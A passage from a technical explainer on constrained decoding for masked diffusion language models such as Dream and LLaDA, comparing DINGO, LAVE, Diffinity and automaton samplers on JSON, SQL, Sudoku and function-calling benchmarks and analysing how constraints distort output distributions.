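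Constraints barely changed the share of correct answers on SQL and maths. More than a quarter of Dream's SQL queries broke the constraint, but repairing them all raised the share of correct answers by just 0.3 points. The SQL automaton allows only tables and columns that exist in the database. A model that has invented a column probably can't identify the right one, so forcing it to choose from the real ones tends to give a valid query with the wrong answer. On the maths problems, LLaDA's accuracy even fell slightly, from 49.6% to 49.2%.

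The Sudoku result is the clearest evidence that constraints do more than repair the damage from parallel filling. Dream had 32 steps for 32 tokens, so it filled one token at a time, and the constraint still raised its score by 56 points. The automaton keeps Dream from overwriting the digits that the puzzle provides, which it often does when unconstrained. The automaton doesn't check the rules of Sudoku, but with those digits preserved, Dream solves most of the puzzles.

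Dang and Ermon also report that accuracy on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, rose from 53.6% to 100%. This is weak evidence about the model, because the automaton for that task accepts only correct sums that use the given numbers and reach the target. That is also why the unconstrained model's validity and correctness were the same number.

### Random draws

Programmers raise the temperature when they want varied outputs, for example to generate several candidates and pick the best. Without a constraint, raising it from 0 to 1 cut Dream's correct JSON calls from 63.9% to 22.3%, mostly because far more calls broke the format. With the constrained sampler, the share fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%. The constraint added almost nothing to SQL and maths scores at temperature 0, but it added 37 and 23 points respectively at temperature 1. It prevents random draws from spoiling answers the model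 would otherwise have got right, rather than making the model better at either task.

LLaDA barely needed this protection. Without a constraint, its correct JSON calls fell only from 59.6% to 56.6%. A likely reason is how it chooses positions. LLaDA's rule scores the drawn token, so an unlucky draw gets a low score and is masked again. Dream's entropy rule scores the whole distribution, which is the same whichever token is drawn, so it can keep a bad draw. The LLaDA runs also used blocks of 32 tokens, which may have helped.

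The errors that remain after the constraint are in the content, and some are debatable. A user asked for the weather in Yosemite National Park, located at Mariposa, CA. Dream passed the function the location `Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA`, and the benchmark marked this wrong because its reference answer was `Mariposa, CA`. Another user asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode, and the model added a wind strength of `HIGH` where the reference had `MID`. The schema allows both values, so no grammar could have prevented the mismatch.

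### Filling the certain positions first

Part of the sampler's gain comes from the order in which it fills positions. Dang and Ermon compared two versions that both guarantee valid output. One scores positions with the model's own probabilities, and the other uses the probabilities that remain after the constraint. The table gives the percentage of correct function calls at temperature 0, where xLAM is a second collection of function-calling tasks:

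| Model and task | No constraint | Model's own scores | Constrained scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, xLAM, JSON | 74.6 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| Dream, xLAM, Python | 56.1 | 68.4 | 76.4 |
| Dream, Berkeley live set, Python | 22.4 | 61.5 | 69.7 |
| LLaDA, xLAM, Python | 60.1 | 58.7 | 71.4 |
| LLaDA, Berkeley live set, Python | 50.3 | 61.5 | 64.0 |

The most striking result is LLaDA's on xLAM in Python. With the model's own scores, every constrained output was valid, but fewer were correct than without a constraint. Changing only the decoding order then raised correctness by almost 13 points.

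To see why the order matters, suppose a function call must start with a square bracket, but the model gives the bracket a probability of 2% in the first position and `The`, the start of an explanation in English, 80%. LLaDA's rule uses the model's own score of 2%, so the decoder masks the position again and fills others first, while the model's predictions for them still fit an English explanation. If the decoder uses the constrained score instead, which is 100% because the constraint rules out every other token, it places the bracket immediately. The model's predictions in the next step are then based on a text that begins like a function call.

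Constrained scores thus have much the same effect as writing a template in advance, except that the decoder determines which tokens are certain. They help little when the model already produces the format reliably, and Dream's JSON calls on xLAM were slightly worse with them. On Sudoku, they helped most with the hardest puzzles, those with the fewest digits filled in.

### DINGO, and constraints on ordinary prose

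Suresh and colleagues report that DINGO improved on unconstrained decoding by up to 68 percentage points on GSM-Symbolic and a JSON benchmark. That is the largest gain in any of their settings, and a gain that large is possible only when the baseline fails on most outputs. In Dang and Ermon's experiments, unconstrained Dream already met the GSM-Symbolic format 80.2% of the time, so no method could have raised validity there by more than 20 points. Correctness hardly changed when constraints were added.

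*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) reports a much less favorable result for DINGO in an independent test, and presents a competing method called Diffinity. Diffinity works on PLAID, a different kind of diffusion model that refines a sequence of vectors and converts them into words only at the end. At each step, Diffinity computes the probability that the current vectors would turn into a valid text, and adjusts them slightly to increase that probability.

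For comparison, LLaDA with DINGO generated English text under 110 patterns. A pattern might require a certain word in second place, or two words with exactly three others between them, and the required words were chosen at random from the hundred most common in English. The output satisfied the patterns almost every time, but the text was terrible. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, rose from 23.9 without a constraint to 222.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the outputs an average fluency score of about 4 out of 100.

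Diffinity met 92.9% of the patterns with a perplexity of 60.0, about the same as PLAID's 61.6 without a constraint, though its fluency was 35.8 compared with PLAID's 46.0. PLAID is a much weaker model than LLaDA, so fluent sentences that fit the patterns clearly exist, and the patterns themselves do not explain the loss of quality.

DINGO's treatment of masks may explain part of this. As long as some masks remain, the search treats any of them as able to hold the required word without penalty. It can therefore fill the other positions with the words the model rates most probable and leave the required word until the end, when it has to go wherever a mask is left. But one or two misplaced words would hardly reduce fluency to 4 out of 100, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. Kim and colleagues give no fluency score for LLaDA without a constraint, so it is hard to say how much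 of the loss in fluency DINGO caused.

On 70 JSON schemas, LLaDA with DINGO satisfied the constraint in 63.3% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on every schema. DINGO guarantees only that its output can be extended to a valid one, so some failures may have been unfinished outputs.

These results are easier to reconcile with the function-calling results than they seem. A function-call grammar pushes the model towards the answer it should give when a user asks for a function call, whereas requiring a random word in a fixed place pushes it away from anything it would have written.

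### Comparison with left-to-right models

A developer could also avoid the whole problem by using a left-to-right model with an established grammar tool. Zhang and colleagues compared the two options with models of similar size. They let the diffusion models fill one token per step, which gives the best quality and gives up the speed advantage. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs in a single attempt:

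| Model and constraint | JSON | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA with LAVE | 54.0 | 26.8 |
| Dream with LAVE | 54.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with LLGuidance | 56.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with LLGuidance | 57.9 | 60.4 |

On JSON, all four models score within 4 points of each other. On C++, Qwen2.5-7B is more than 21 points ahead of Dream, even though Dream was developed from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Constraints had almost no effect on this gap. They raised Dream's score by 1.2 points and left Qwen's unchanged, so the gap comes from how well the models program.

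Function calls are somewhere in between. In Python format on the live set, the sampler raised Dream's score from 22.4% to 69.7% and LLaDA's from 50.3% to 64.0%. Dang and Ermon compare this with 70.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 80.1% for Qwen3-8B. The scores for these two left-to-right models come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so prompts and decoding settings may differ. Still, the constraint raised Dream's score from too low to be useful for this task to roughly the same as Llama's.

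Left-to-right models also struggle with constraints. GPT-2 Large with the Guidance tool satisfied only 20.5% of the English patterns from Kim and colleagues. When the next required word was unlikely, the model could delay it by adding letters to the current word, and it often did so until it ran out of tokens. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and stronger models probably do this less often.

### How far the output still follows the model

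Ideally, a constraint would remove invalid texts without changing the relative probabilities of the valid ones. If the model writes one valid text twice as often as another, it should still do so under the constraint. None of the methods for masked diffusion models achieves this in general, even those that are exact at every step.

A model with two positions and two letters can show the problem. The model puts `a` in the first position 90% of the time and `b` 10% of the time. The second letter is `b` 10% of the time after an `a`, and always after a `b`. The constraint requires the second letter to be `b`.

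| String | Probability | Valid? | Share among valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aa` | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | no | |
| `ab` | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | yes | 47% |
| `bb` | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | yes | 53% |

Suppose the decoder fills the first position first. Both letters can still lead to a valid string, so the constraint has no effect yet, and the decoder writes `a` 90% of the time. In the next step the constraint forces a `b`, so the output is `ab` 90% of the time instead of the correct 47%.

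Now suppose the model fills the second position first. The constraint forces a `b` there, and the model then predicts the first letter conditioned on that `b`. This gives `a` the correct probability, 0.09 / 0.19, or 47%.

In their analysis of left-to-right models, Alpay and Senturk describe the correction that the first order lacks. The decoder should multiply each candidate token's probability by the probability that the model, after writing that token, would finish with a valid text. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for `a` and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for `b`, as in the table. A completability check tests only whether the second factor is zero, so the distortion depends on how much that factor varies among the permitted tokens. Here it is ten times as high for `b` as for `a`. If it were the same for both, the check would give the right answer.

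The automaton sampler does estimate the factor, but it has to use the model's separate predictions for each position. Before either position is filled, the model gives `b` a probability of 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 in the second position, whatever the first letter is. The sampler therefore multiplies both candidates by 0.19, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and `a` keeps its 90%.

Choosing positions by their constrained probabilities solves this example. The constrained probability of `b` in the second position is 100%, against 90% for `a` in the first, so the decoder fills the second position first and gets the right shares. This works because the constraint concerns only one position. When a constraint ties several positions together, as a rule that brackets must match does, there may be no certain token to start with.

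If the decoder fills both positions in one step, it is harder to say what it should be faithful to. Without a constraint, the model would produce `ab` with probability 0.9 × 0.19 = 17.1% and `bb` with probability 0.1 × 0.19 = 1.9%. Discarding the invalid outputs would leave `ab` with 90%, the same as the sampler gives. The sampler therefore follows the one-step process exactly, but filling the positions in parallel has distorted the dependence between letters that the model learned.

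Suresh and colleagues call DINGO provably distribution-preserving, meaning that it returns the most probable valid string under the separate predictions of each step. If DINGO fills both positions in the example at once, it compares 0.171 for `ab` with 0.019 for `bb` and returns `ab`, but the most probable valid string under the model's joint distribution is `bb`.

How large these distortions are in practice is mostly unknown for masked diffusion models, but Kim and colleagues tested other kinds of model. They required each sentence to start with either `It` or a fixed opening, which they lengthened from `The` to `The first` to `The first rule of Fight Club is`. Longer openings are much less likely, so the ratio of the fixed opening to `It` should fall. Estimated with Llama-3.1-8B, it should be about 10 to 1 for `The`, 1 to 9 for `The first`, and less than 1 to 500,000 for the longest opening.

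GPT-2 Small, masked from left to right, generated the fixed opening in 110, 126 and 112 of 200 sentences in the three cases. It selected the first word without accounting for how unlikely the rest of the opening was. Diffinity, which processes the whole sentence at once, generated 169 sentences with the fixed opening and 30 with `It` in the first case, 5 and 176 in the second, and 0 and 180 in the third. A masked diffusion model that fills positions in any order might do better than GPT-2, depending on which positions it fills first.

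Constraints also affect how much the outputs vary, which matters to a programmer who generates ten programs and keeps one that passes the tests. For LLaDA's C++, the forced left-to-right order hardly changed the share of problems solved in one attempt, but it reduced the share solved in at least one of ten attempts from 24.9% to 16.2%. With Dream, LAVE raised the single-attempt share from 25.6% to 33.5% and the ten-attempt share from 28.1% to 41.4%, so the constrained model produced a wider range of useful programs.

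Each of the remaining distortions affects only one method. LAVE's false rejections favour tokens that leave holes that are easy to fill. This did no obvious harm to Dream's JSON at 32 steps, since valid files were as likely to be correct with LAVE as without it. The intersection method's fallback ignores the model's probabilities altogether, so its rate of correct answers is low. An automaton sampler with an NFA favours strings that the automaton can accept in several ways. Dang and Ermon used an NFA only for SQL, where accuracy did not fall. But the equivalent DFA would be too large to build, so the accuracy of exact sampling on that task is unknown.
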